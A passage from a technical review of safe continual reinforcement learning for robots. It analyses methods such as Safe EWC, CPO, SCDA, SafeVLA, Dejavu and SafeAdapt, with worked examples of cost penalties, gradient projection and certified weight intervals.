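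Coursey and colleagues calculated the multiplier of 5 in the pilot by dividing the highest reward of PPO with EWC by its highest cost. They kept it for the mug task, where the reward and cost scales are very different. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the arm's rewards range from 0 to 10 per step, so a tilt of 2 degrees cancels the largest possible reward and a fallen mug subtracts 450 points per step. The same calculation for the mug task would have given a multiplier of about 10/90, or 0.11. A multiplier 45 times as large gives the arm a strong incentive to stay away from the mug and leave the task undone.

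Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes the importance estimates instead:

$$F_i \approx \operatorname{mean}_n\left[\frac{g_{n,i}^2}{1 + c_n}\right]$$

Here $g_{n,i}$ is the slope of the log-probability of sampled action $n$ with respect to weight $i$. Actions with a high cost $c_n$ count less. This is meant to protect the weights that produce low-cost behaviour and let later training overwrite those that produce violations.

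### Results

The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by how much the reward had risen during training. In the mug benchmark, success rate replaces reward in this calculation. Total cost is the sum of the costs recorded during training, divided by the number of visits.

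| Benchmark | Method | Reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
| | CPO | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| | PPO with EWC | 2,036.6 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| | Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067.1 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 ± 3,416.7 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282.1 | 0.022 | 9,181.0 ± 3,031.0 |
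| | CPO | 2,708.7 | 0.303 | 886.4 ± 85.7 |
| | PPO with EWC | 3,645.3 | 0.008 | 11,061.7 ± 2,273.2 |
| | Safe EWC | 2,689.9 | 0.051 | 312.4 ± 65.5 |
| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 3,739.7 | 0.006 | 11,208.5 ± 1,457.2 |
| Arm and mug | PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| | PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
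| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

Protecting old behaviour did not make the robots safe. PPO with EWC incurred about thirteen times the safety cost of CPO on HalfCheetah and about twelve times on Ant. CPO kept costs low but forgot more than any other method in the table. On the two running robots, Safe EWC kept costs low and forgot fairly little, but lost some speed.

On HalfCheetah, however, the gap in cost between Safe EWC and CPO is small compared with the variation between runs and tasks, and which method has the lower cost changes from task to task. With the front leg missing, the total cost was 39 for CPO and 359 for Safe EWC. In the pilot, it was 630 for CPO and 17 for Safe EWC. The gap on Ant is much clearer, but CPO's Ant figures match the pilot's for every task, so they presumably come from the same runs and don't confirm the result a second time.

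A method can limit cost without forgetting as much as CPO does. CPPO-PID, another method in the study, automatically adjusts a penalty on cost during training. On HalfCheetah it forgot no more than PPO with EWC, and its total cost was 576.5. CPO often learns a task faster than the PPO-based methods, so it may have more performance to lose when the task changes.

Coursey and colleagues also tried replay, with a buffer of five million past experiences. This method earned a reward of only 504.9 on HalfCheetah and ran out of computer memory on the other two benchmarks.

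The study does not test PPO with the reward penalty but without EWC, so it cannot show how much of Safe EWC's low cost comes from remembering safe behaviour and how much from penalising unsafe behaviour again in each task.

### Why protecting low-cost behaviour failed

Cost-Fisher EWC violated the speed limits about as much as plain PPO with EWC. One reason is that the cost of speeding is 0 or 1, so its formula still counts a violation half as much as a safe step. If every sampled step broke the limit, the method would halve all the importances, which has the same effect as halving the EWC strength $\lambda$. In the pilot, a larger $\lambda$ did not reliably improve remembering, so a change of this size may make little difference.

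The method also gives the robot no incentive to learn safe behaviour in the first place. The reward still favours speed, so the robot runs above the limit whenever it can. The low-cost steps in its data may just be the first steps of each run, while it is still accelerating. Cost-Fisher EWC would then most strongly protect the movements that lead to speeding.

Marking a weight as free to change does not make the change a safe one, either. The current task's reward determines the direction, and on the running robots it points towards more speed. (The printed algorithm for Cost-Fisher EWC still contains Safe EWC's reward penalty, but the text says that the method omits it, and the high costs agree with the text.)

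The formula has more effect with the mug, because an action taken while the mug lies flat counts only 1/91 as much as one taken while it stands upright. But the total cost was about the same as for plain PPO with EWC, and forgetting was higher.

### An arm that keeps away from the mug

Safe EWC's average cost in the mug benchmark is a little over a third of CPO's, but it completes 14% of its tasks, while CPO completes 85%. The per-task results make Safe EWC's safety look even less convincing.

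| Task | CPO success | CPO total cost | Safe EWC success | Safe EWC total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close faucet | 65% | 106,108 | 3% | 16,750 |
| Push button | 100% | 8,388 | 39% | 42,172 |
| Close drawer | 90% | 91,957 | 0% | 16,121 |

Safe EWC has lower costs than CPO only on the faucet and the drawer, which it almost never closes. An arm that stays away from its goal is unlikely to touch a mug in the way. On the button, where Safe EWC succeeds more often, its cost is five times CPO's. Plain PPO, which ignores the mug, pushes the button every time at a cost of only 4,296. These costs vary widely between runs, but they give little reason to think that Safe EWC learned to work safely around the mug.

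The researchers' limit for CPO may also have been far stricter than they intended. They set it at 25 because they considered a 25-degree tilt acceptable, but CPO limits the total cost, not the angle. Over 500 steps, a total of 25 allows an average tilt of 0.05 degrees, and a single step with the mug on its side uses more than three times that total. If the code applied the limit in the usual way, this may help explain why CPPO-PID succeeded only 1% of the time and PPO-Lag, a related method, 12%. A multiplier or limit chosen for the mug's scale might improve results for all these methods, including Safe EWC.

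### More violations when the task changes

The arm must avoid tipping the mug in every task, but CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task came up a second time. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

Forgetting cannot fully explain the first jump, because the robot had never learned to push the button safely. It had learned to reach the faucet without tipping the mug, but pushing the button requires different movements past the same obstacle. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the robot had practised the button task with the mug in place.

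The same thing can happen when a running robot's damaged leg is repaired. Motor commands that moved the damaged robot at a safe speed may push the repaired one over the limit. Retaining the old commands exactly would not help, because the robot has to adjust them before it has much experience with its repaired body.

Safe EWC showed no such jump at the change to the button task. Coursey and colleagues took this as a sign that it remembered the constraint, but its success rate was low, so it is unclear how often the arm came near the mug. In their wider comparison of costs during training, violations rose at the start of tasks for every method they plotted.

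*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tries to prevent this rise by predicting changes. Its method, LILAC+, tightens its constraints when it expects conditions to change faster than the policy can adapt. It also turns the remaining cost allowance $B_t$ into a limit for each step, in the simplest case $B_t/N_t$, where $N_t$ is the number of steps left. An allowance of 25 with 500 steps to go gives a limit of 0.05. If each violation has a cost of 1, as on the running robots, this limit rules out every violation. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the limit, LILAC+ replaces it.

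In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, LILAC+ had fewer violations than methods with fixed constraints or no constraints. Tomashevskiy notes that LILAC+'s safety depends on accurate predictions and on at least one action being permitted.

### Total cost does not measure retained safety

Total cost counts every violation recorded during training, including those a robot commits while learning a task for the first time. Suppose robot A has a cost of 400 on its first visit to a task and 0 on its second, while robot B has 50 and then 100. B has the lower total cost, averaging 75 per visit to A's 200, but only A was safer on its second visit than on its first.

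Slow learners also have an advantage on the speed benchmarks. In the pilot, the PPO-based methods moved Ant too slowly to break the limit much during the first four to five million of eight million steps. CPO learned to run earlier, so it had more time to break the limit. This probably explains part of Safe EWC's lead on Ant, though Safe EWC's costs stayed below CPO's even after it had learned to run.

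The two methods also have different targets. CPO allows a cost of up to 25 and does not reward the robot for going lower, whereas Safe EWC deducts reward for every violation. A robot that stays exactly at CPO's limit satisfies its constraint but still accumulates cost throughout training.

The recorded costs are probably averages taken at intervals, so it would also be a mistake to read the totals as numbers of violations. In the pilot, PPO with EWC had a total of 25,044 per visit on the intact HalfCheetah. If each violation counted once, the robot would have broken the limit in only 2.5% of a million steps, yet the researchers report that it ignored the limit and ran as fast as it could. SafePO, the software library that supplied the pilot's CPO code, tracks cost per episode. The totals are still useful for ranking the methods.

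A direct test would be to freeze the policy after each new task, run it on all the old tasks, and compare its costs there with those from before the new training. The study doesn't do this for either reward or cost. It measures forgetting only when the robot returns to a task, and only by reward or success. *SafeAdapt* (2026) checks the old task's safety directly after an update, and finds that EWC can fail to preserve it.

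### A penalty with no gradient

Coursey and colleagues also tested a version of Safe EWC that adds five times the cost to the loss instead of penalizing the reward. On HalfCheetah, the average total cost rose from 393.1 to 6,422.6. They suggest the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss.

But the results are identical to those of PPO with EWC and no safety penalty: a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242, and a total cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. Even a weak penalty should have changed some of these digits.

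The likely reason is that the penalty had no effect on training. The simulator returns the cost as a number, and a recorded number does not change when the weights change. For a recorded cost $c$,

$$\nabla_\theta (L + 5c) = \nabla_\theta L$$

The weights do affect the expected cost, because they determine how likely each action is. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) set out how to calculate that effect from samples. For a single action,

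$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The measured cost is still a constant, but it now multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability.

Suppose a robot has one weight $\theta$, runs too fast with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and incurs a cost of 1 when it does. At $\theta = 0$, $p$ is 0.5 and the expected cost has a slope of $p(1-p) = 0.25$. Adding five times the cost to the loss should therefore add a slope of 1.25 and make speeding less likely. But adding the recorded cost adds a slope of zero, however large the multiplier, because the recorded cost is a constant.

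Putting the cost in the reward avoids the problem because PPO computes advantages from rewards and multiplies them by ratios of action probabilities. A cost term in the loss can also work if it multiplies cost advantages by the same ratios. PPO-Lag subtracts a term of this kind from PPO's objective, and its total cost on HalfCheetah was 830.6. The ablation therefore gives no evidence that a working penalty should go in the reward rather than the loss.

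### Hard constraints

Coursey and colleagues leave hard constraints as an open problem, giving rocket engines as an example of a system that must never violate its limits. They think such systems may need methods that strictly prevent a model from forgetting safety-critical behaviour. EWC's penalty cannot do this. Even remembering the old behaviour perfectly would not be enough if a broken leg or a new goal made that behaviour unsafe.

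Ganie and Jagannathan (2026) start instead from control theory in *Safety Aware Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Tracking Control of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems*. They use barrier Lyapunov functions, which typically grow without bound as the system approaches the edge of its safe set. Their controller keeps the output inside that set at all times while it continues to learn, and they demonstrate it on a two-link arm. This approach works well for limits on the arm's own motion. To protect a mug the same way, an engineer would also have to describe mathematically which arm movements could tip it.

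## A robot arm adapted after deployment: joint limits as average costs

The runners and the arm with the mug are simulated, so a violation damages nothing. Safe Continual Domain Adaptation (SCDA) uses the same two components, a limit on average cost and an EWC penalty, on a real KUKA robot arm. Josip Josifovski and collaborators presented the method in March 2025. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a 2026 survey of self-improving robots by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, assesses it.

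SCDA first trains a policy in a simulator that varies physical properties, such as friction, from run to run. This technique, called domain randomisation, produces a policy that works on many possible arms but is not especially well suited to any of them. SCDA then continues training the policy on the real arm, because no simulator matches the arm exactly and the arm's properties change over time.

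The "old task" here is the whole range of simulated conditions, which is broader than what the EWC penalty protected in the earlier cases. The penalty holds the weights near a general policy, while adapting to the real arm pushes them towards a specialised one. Zhou and colleagues note that the penalty applies only to the policy. SCDA's learned estimates of future reward and cost remain free to change, which seems right because an estimate of how often a simulated arm hits its limits may be wrong for the real one.

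### Three stages of the safe learning rule

The learning rule comes from *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024). It compares the policy's average cost with the limit and allows a band on either side. Suppose the limit is 25 and the band runs from 20 to 30. Above 30, the update only lowers the cost. Below 20, the policy is clearly safe, so the update only raises the reward. Within the band, the update is designed to do both. An older rule switched from one to the other at the limit, which can make training swing back and forth between lowering the cost and raising the reward.

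In the middle stage, the aims may conflict. Write $g_r$ for the direction in which a change of weights raises the reward fastest, and $g_c$ for the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If the angle $\theta$ between them is at most 90°, the rule simply averages them. If it is larger, the rule first removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c, \qquad g_c^+ = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r, \qquad g = \frac{g_r^+ + g_c^+}{2}$$

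For example, a policy with two weights might have a reward gradient $g_r = (4, 0)$ and a cost-reducing gradient $g_c = (-1, 1)$, which are 135° apart. Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with $g_c$ is −1, so a small step in that direction would raise the cost, because the reward gradient is longer and dominates the average. Projection gives $g_r^+ = (2, 2)$ and $g_c^+ = (0, 1)$, whose average is (1, 1.5). The dot product of this average with $g_r$ is 4 and with $g_c$ is 0.5, so a step of 0.01 along it raises the reward by about 0.04 and lowers the cost by about 0.005.

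This works for any conflicting pair, because

$$g \cdot g_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_r \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta, \qquad g \cdot g_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_c \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

and neither product can be negative. At exactly 180° both are zero and the policy stays where it is.

Gu and colleagues instead justify projecting by saying that the projected update is longer than the plain average. That is true in the example (1.80 against 1.58) but not in general. With $g_c = (-1, 0.1)$, the projected update is about 0.25 long and the plain average 1.5. The projected update is still better, because the plain average would raise the cost.

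The rule has several weaknesses on a real arm. The argument for it assumes small steps and exact gradients, but a robot estimates its gradients from a limited number of noisy runs. While a policy is clearly safe, its updates don't take cost into account, so it tends to drift back towards the limit. When Gu and colleagues shrank the band to nothing in their experiments, the average cost settled at the limit, not at zero. In some simulated tasks, they began enforcing safety only after 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, a delay that would be unacceptable on hardware.

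EWC adds a third direction to the update, a pull towards the old weights. If an implementation adds this pull after the projection, the combined update can be unsafe. In the example, a pull of (0, −1) turns (1, 1.5) into (1, 0.5), and the dot product with $g_c$ falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The cost then rises, even though the old weights may have been safe.

### Reaching four targets

In the reaching experiment, the arm adapts to four targets in turn. Each joint has a limit of 150 or 80 degrees in either direction. The researchers compared five strategies, with the safe learning rule and the continual learning penalty switched on or off, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

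Adapting for reward alone made the arm overshoot into its joint limits. The starting policy had learned to move safely in simulation, but the reward was only for reaching a target, so adaptation did not preserve that behavior. The running robots failed in the same way.

With the safe rule but without EWC, the policy overfitted to the current target and lost some of its general ability to reach the others. A cost limit cannot prevent this, because the arm can miss an old target while staying within its joint limits.

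Only the combination improved on the starting policy across all the targets. This is a demanding comparison, because the starting policy could already reach in many directions and a method that only avoided forgetting would have tied with it. But EWC is probably easier to apply successfully here than in the earlier cases. All four targets require the same kind of movement on the same arm, under the same joint limits, so a single set of weights can plausibly suit them all, whereas no single set could suit all the tasks for the two-weight network on the circle.

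### Grasping on the real arm

The second task was to grasp an object. Adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 60% on the real arm, and to 40% in a realistic simulation. The average cost went from −0.1 to 0. The minus sign suggests the researchers recorded violations as negative numbers, in which case zero means none occurred.

The sample was small. If each policy had ten attempts, successes rose from two to six, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance about 17% of the time. The measured cost is even less certain, because a policy that breaks its limits in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without a violation about 6% of the time. The object also stood in only one position, so the test cannot show whether the arm kept its general grasping skill or learned one grasp well, which is what EWC is meant to influence.

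Zhou and colleagues report that the robot arm adapted with less forgetting and controlled average costs "under the tested conditions". They would check the policy's costs under both the old and the new conditions before anyone relies on it again, and would also count the adaptation trials.

### The stop at the joint limit

When a joint reaches its limit, SCDA ends the episode. This stop is ordinary code outside the policy, so no later training can weaken it. Training only makes stops less frequent. Without the stop, the trained policy would usually keep the arm within its range, but not always.

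Ending the episode also changes what the cost limit means. Each episode can then contain at most one violation, so if a stop has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the average cost equals the fraction of episodes that end in a stop. A limit of 0.05 allows one episode in twenty to end this way. This is easier to interpret than the limit of 25 in the mug task, but the constraint on the policy is still soft.

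The stop has to allow for braking. A joint that turns at 60 degrees per second and can slow down by 300 degrees per second every second needs another 6 degrees to come to rest. If the 80-degree limit is a true physical boundary, the stop must act at 74 degrees. The stop also constrains only joint angles, so the arm can still knock over a cup with every joint well inside its range.

### Average limits in a vision-language-action model

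Zhou and colleagues write that limits on expected cost "can still permit individual violations" and mean little unless the cost captures the physical hazard. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both points in a much larger application of the idea. It applied constrained reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model that finds and picks up objects in simulated homes.

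Their method subtracts cost from reward with a multiplier $\lambda$ that adjusts itself:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

$J_C$ is the current average cost, $b$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size, set to 0.035. When the cost is 10 above the limit, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.35, which gives safety more weight in the next round of training. Once the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. The method therefore steers the cost toward the limit and, like the rule in SCDA, does not push it to zero. Zhang and colleagues set $b$ at 20% of the cost that the same model reached when trained for reward alone.

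| Task | Success, reward only | Success, with cost limit | Cost per episode, reward only | Cost per episode, with cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.356 | 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.076 | 0.372 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.364 | 8.084 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success rose slightly on each, so this robot did not become safer by avoiding the task, as the arm that kept away from the mug did. In scenes built to make every attempt fail, its average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the model trained on reward alone.

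Each violation has a cost of 1, and the robot that fetches objects still commits about eight violations per episode, roughly what its limit permits. Because all violations count equally, this figure does not distinguish bumping into a wall from touching a hot stove. Zhang and colleagues chose this scheme for clarity and list weighting costs by severity as future work.

The limit also held less well when conditions differed from those in training. The limit for finding an object was about 2.3, but the average cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 when the researchers changed the colours, the lighting, the materials or all three in the test homes. The training scenes mattered even more, because a cost limit can teach a robot to avoid only the hazards it meets in training. A model trained with the same constraint in simple one-room scenes, without the deliberately placed hazards, had a cost of 5.01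 in the full test.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model once for each task, then tested it in new homes, with altered instructions and under visual changes. They did not train it further and measure its costs again. Their demonstration on a real two-armed robot, which avoids obstacles while picking things up, also uses a finished policy. The low costs are therefore no evidence that the safe behaviour would survive a new round of training.

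Later work on these models criticizes the soft limit itself. *VLSA* (2025) notes that such training includes no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot acts. *ShieldVLA* (2026) chooses between reward and safety based on the robot's current state instead of the policy's average cost. The current state is more useful for this choice because a policy with a low average cost can still be one movement away from a collision. ShieldVLA learns to estimate from camera images which situations are still safe, pursues reward in those situations, and trains for recovery near the edge of the safe region. Compared with SafeVLA, it cut the cost by a further 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13. However, its safety estimate is learned, and the remaining cost is not zero.

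### Risk over many updates

A robot that keeps adapting takes a new risk with every update. Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of at least one violation in $K$ rounds by $\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_K$, where $\delta_k$ is an upper bound on the chance of a violation in round $k$. At 1% per round, the bound reaches 50% after fifty rounds. They add that the rounds include rejected trials and resets, when a robot can do damage even if it adopts no new policy.

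Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, keep a similar sum finite. Their method, Dejavu, trains each new policy in simulation and, before the policy controls the robot, tests it on runs recorded under the current, safe policy. It weights each run by how likely the new policy would have been to act in the same way, relative to the current one. Suppose the current policy makes a risky movement in 10% of runs, at a cost of 1 each time, and the new one would make it in 30%. Each recorded run with that movement then counts three times, so the estimated average cost is 0.3.

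Dejavu accepts the new policy only if a cautious upper bound on this average is below the limit. It also divides a fixed allowance for mistakes over all future tests. In the simplest version, test $k$, counted from zero, receives

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the first three tests have at most a 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe policy, and the sum over all tests never exceeds 5%, however long the robot is used. Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators. An inaccurate simulator can make the test need more data, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

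The reweighting limits how far a policy can move in one update. The weights multiply over the steps of a run, so if the new policy makes each action in a 100-step run 1.1 times as likely, the run gets a weight of almost 14,000. Dejavu caps the weights, and when the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low. The new policy must therefore stay close to the old one, as under EWC, but in its actions rather than its network parameters.

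SCDA could not simply add this test. Dejavu requires that the new policy has not learned from the current policy's runs on the real robot, but SCDA's second phase is designed to learn from such runs. The robot must also still behave as it did when the runs were recorded, and a worn joint or a new gripper would change its behavior. Dejavu again certifies only an expected cost.

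## Grid worlds with certified weights: updates that cannot undo safety

Dejavu tests each new policy before it controls the robot. *SafeAdapt*, which Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker of Imperial College London posted in April 2026, instead works out in advance which settings of the weights are safe, and keeps all later training within that set. The new policies then need no further safety test, whatever data or algorithm produced them. The paper demonstrates this in small grid worlds, and follows a decade of work on limiting where training may move a model's parameters.

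### Limits on a policy's parameters

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, gave each task $t$ a policy with parameters $\alpha_t$ and required

$$A_t\,\alpha_t \le b_t, \qquad \alpha_t = L s_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ and $b_t$ expresses one linear limit. The matrix $L$ contains building blocks that all tasks share, and $s_t$ sets how much task $t$ uses each one. Learning a new task changes $L$, which also shifts the parameters of the old tasks. So in each round, the method first updates the parameters without regard to the limits, then moves them to a nearby point that satisfies the limits of every task so far.

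For a simple controller, a limit on the parameters can be equivalent to a limit on the output. Suppose a motor pushes a cart with force $\alpha x$, where $x$ is the cart's distance from its target, up to 2 metres in either direction. The force stays within 10 newtons exactly when $\alpha$ is between −5 and 5.

On a simulated quadrotor, the method's parameters satisfied the limits after one observation of the task, while two methods without constraints needed 545 and 510. The researchers had specified the "safe" regions of parameters beforehand, so the test shows that the method keeps parameters within such regions, but not that the regions made the flight safe. Bou Ammar and colleagues also prove that the method's regret, its total loss beyond that of the best fixed choice within the limits, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

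In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, so an engineer cannot simply write down the safe region as a few linear limits.

### An interval for every weight

In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) use data to compute a region of weights for deep networks. After training a classifier on a task, their method, InterContiNet, forms a box by giving each weight an interval around its trained value. It shrinks the box until even the worst network inside would keep a chosen share of the accuracy, then keeps the weights inside the box during all later training. In one experiment, accuracy on the first task was 95.3% and the share was set at 95%, so accuracy on that task's training data could never fall below about 90.5%.

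Each new task gets its own box, which must lie inside the previous one. Suppose a weight may range from 1.5 to 2.5 and the next task moves it to 2.3. Its new interval can extend at most 0.2 to either side, so its width falls from 1 to 0.4 or less.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest box that meets the requirement. They report that InterContiNet's intervals tend to collapse and that its training is numerically unstable. In a test on handwritten digits, their method computed a box in 13 seconds, while InterContiNet took 52 seconds.

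Both methods guarantee an average accuracy, which still permits individual errors. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allow for the possibility that a sample may not represent the whole task. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the certified accuracy on the sample must exceed the target by 3.9 percentage points. SafeAdapt uses their method to find the box but requires the policy to choose safely in every dangerous state. It lists all of these states, so it needs no margin for sampling error.

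### Labels, a box and clipping

SafeAdapt starts from a rule $U(s,a)$ that an engineer supplies. The rule gives 1 if action $a$ in state $s$ has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and the rule gives 1 for every move into a hole. A program can apply the rule cell by cell, so the engineer does not have to model the whole environment.

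A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. SafeAdapt lists every such state with its safe actions. The list includes states that the old policy never visits, because an updated policy may take a different route and reach them.

The method then builds a box around the old weights $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$, allowing weight $i$ to move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction. It solves

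$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{worst-case safety score in the box} > \delta$$

The sum of logarithms increases with the volume of the box. It also penalizes intervals of nearly zero width, because the logarithm of a tiny number is very negative. The safety score is the lowest total probability that the policy gives to safe actions in any safety-critical state.

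During training on the new task, the agent learns by PPO. After each gradient step, SafeAdapt clips every weight to its interval:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ \theta_i^{\text{old}} - \alpha_i),\ \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha_i\big)$$

If a gradient step moves a weight outside its interval, the weight returns to the nearest endpoint, and the other weights keep their updated values. The certificate applies to the policy itself. By contrast, Anisimov and colleagues warn that a guard that overrides unsafe actions at run time may hide the fact that the policy has forgotten safe behaviour.

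### Bounding every network in the box

The box contains infinitely many networks, so no program can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead calculates lower and upper bounds on each layer's output and passes them to the next layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used it to bound how a classifier responds to small changes in an image. SafeAdapt keeps the input fixed and lets the weights vary.

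A small example network has three weights. The agent stands beside a hole, which the network receives as the input 1. A hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot 1)$. The safe action scores $w_2 h$, the unsafe one scores $w_3 h$, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. The old weights are $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0.2$, so the safe action scores 2 and the unsafe one scores 0.4.

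Now let every weight move by up to 0.2. The bounds follow layer by layer:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Hidden unit $h$ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| $w_2$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score of the safe action, $w_2 h$ | 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 | 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64 |
| $w_3$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score of the unsafe action, $w_3 h$ | 0 × 1.8 = 0 | 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 |

The safe action's lowest score, 1.44, is above the unsafe action's highest, 0.88, so every network in the box chooses the safe action. When softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a gap of at least 0.56 gives the safe action a probability of at least 0.64.

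The bounds are reliable but conservative, because they combine the lowest $h$ for the safe action with the highest $h$ for the unsafe one, although both actions share the same $h$. With a half-width of 0.35, the safe action's lower bound is about 1.07 and the unsafe action's upper bound is about 1.29, so the test fails. Yet every network in the box is safe, because $w_2$ is at least 0.65 and $w_3$ is at most 0.55. In this example, the method can certify half-widths up to about 0.31, while the true limit is 0.4.

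These output bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that weights in early layers widen the bounds most, so the intervals allowed for those weights may become so narrow that the layers are effectively frozen. For a larger image classifier, they trained the whole network on the first task but restricted the certified updates to its final part. Gowal and colleagues found that networks can adapt to give much tighter bounds if the training loss includes the bounds. Training the original policy this way might leave more room for later tasks, but the SafeAdapt experiments do not include it.

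### From total probability to a safe choice

The safety score adds up the probabilities of all safe actions, but the agent takes only one action, so a high score is not always enough to make that action safe. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23, and the one unsafe action has 0.39. The safe total is 0.61, but the most likely action is unsafe.

SafeAdapt therefore needs a threshold. If $k$ actions are safe and their total probability exceeds $k/(1+k)$, the most likely action is safe. The proof takes two steps. The average probability of a safe action exceeds

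$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

so at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(1+k)$. The unsafe actions share what remains, which is less than

$$1 - \frac{k}{1+k} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

so no unsafe action can reach that level.

With $k = 3$ safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. If the safe total is 0.76, at least one safe action has a probability of 0.253 or more, while the unsafe actions have only 0.24 in total. If the safe total is 0.74, the three safe actions could have about 0.247 each, and a single unsafe action could have 0.26 and be the most probable. The threshold therefore cannot be lower. Because it rises with $k$, SafeAdapt uses the threshold for the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.

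A policy can be safe and still miss the required probability threshold of 0.5. In an example from Anisimov and colleagues, the safe action is the most likely at 0.25, and four unsafe actions have probability 0.1875 each. SafeAdapt can correct for this by sharpening the probabilities, the reverse of the softening used in distillation. Raising each probability to the power 10 and rescaling increases the safe action's probability to about 0.82 without changing the ranking of the actions.

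### The theorem

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The old policy exceeds the safety threshold before the new training starts.
- After training, the agent acts greedily, which means that it always takes its most likely action.

Under these assumptions, if the lower bound on the safety score exceeds the threshold throughout the box, every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the old task. Clipping keeps the weights inside the box after each update, so the guarantee holds throughout training on the new task.

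The guarantee also covers whole runs of the old task. An agent that starts in a safe state takes a safe action, which leads to another safe state, where the same argument applies. The agent therefore never enters an unsafe state, whichever route it takes.

The assumption that a safe action always exists can fail even in a simple world. Suppose each move on the ice can also slip to either side, and a cell has holes to its right and below. Moving right or down leads into a hole, moving left can slip down, and moving up can slip right. All four actions are unsafe under the rule, so the method could offer no guarantee there. A fast robot arm has the same problem if it can reach a state from which it cannot brake in time. An engineer would have to label the earlier actions that lead there as unsafe too.

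### Clipping compared with EWC

One weight is enough to show how a hard limit differs from a penalty. Suppose the policy acts safely whenever its weight $w$ is positive, the old weight is 2, and the new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. EWC with strength $L$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2 + \tfrac{L}{2}(w-2)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{2L-1}{L+1}$$

The result is positive only if $L$ exceeds 0.5. If the new task's optimum is −10 instead, $L$ must exceed 5. Suppose SafeAdapt has certified the interval from 0.1 to 3.9.

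| EWC strength $L$ | EWC, new optimum −1 | EWC, new optimum −10 | Clipping, either optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.1 |
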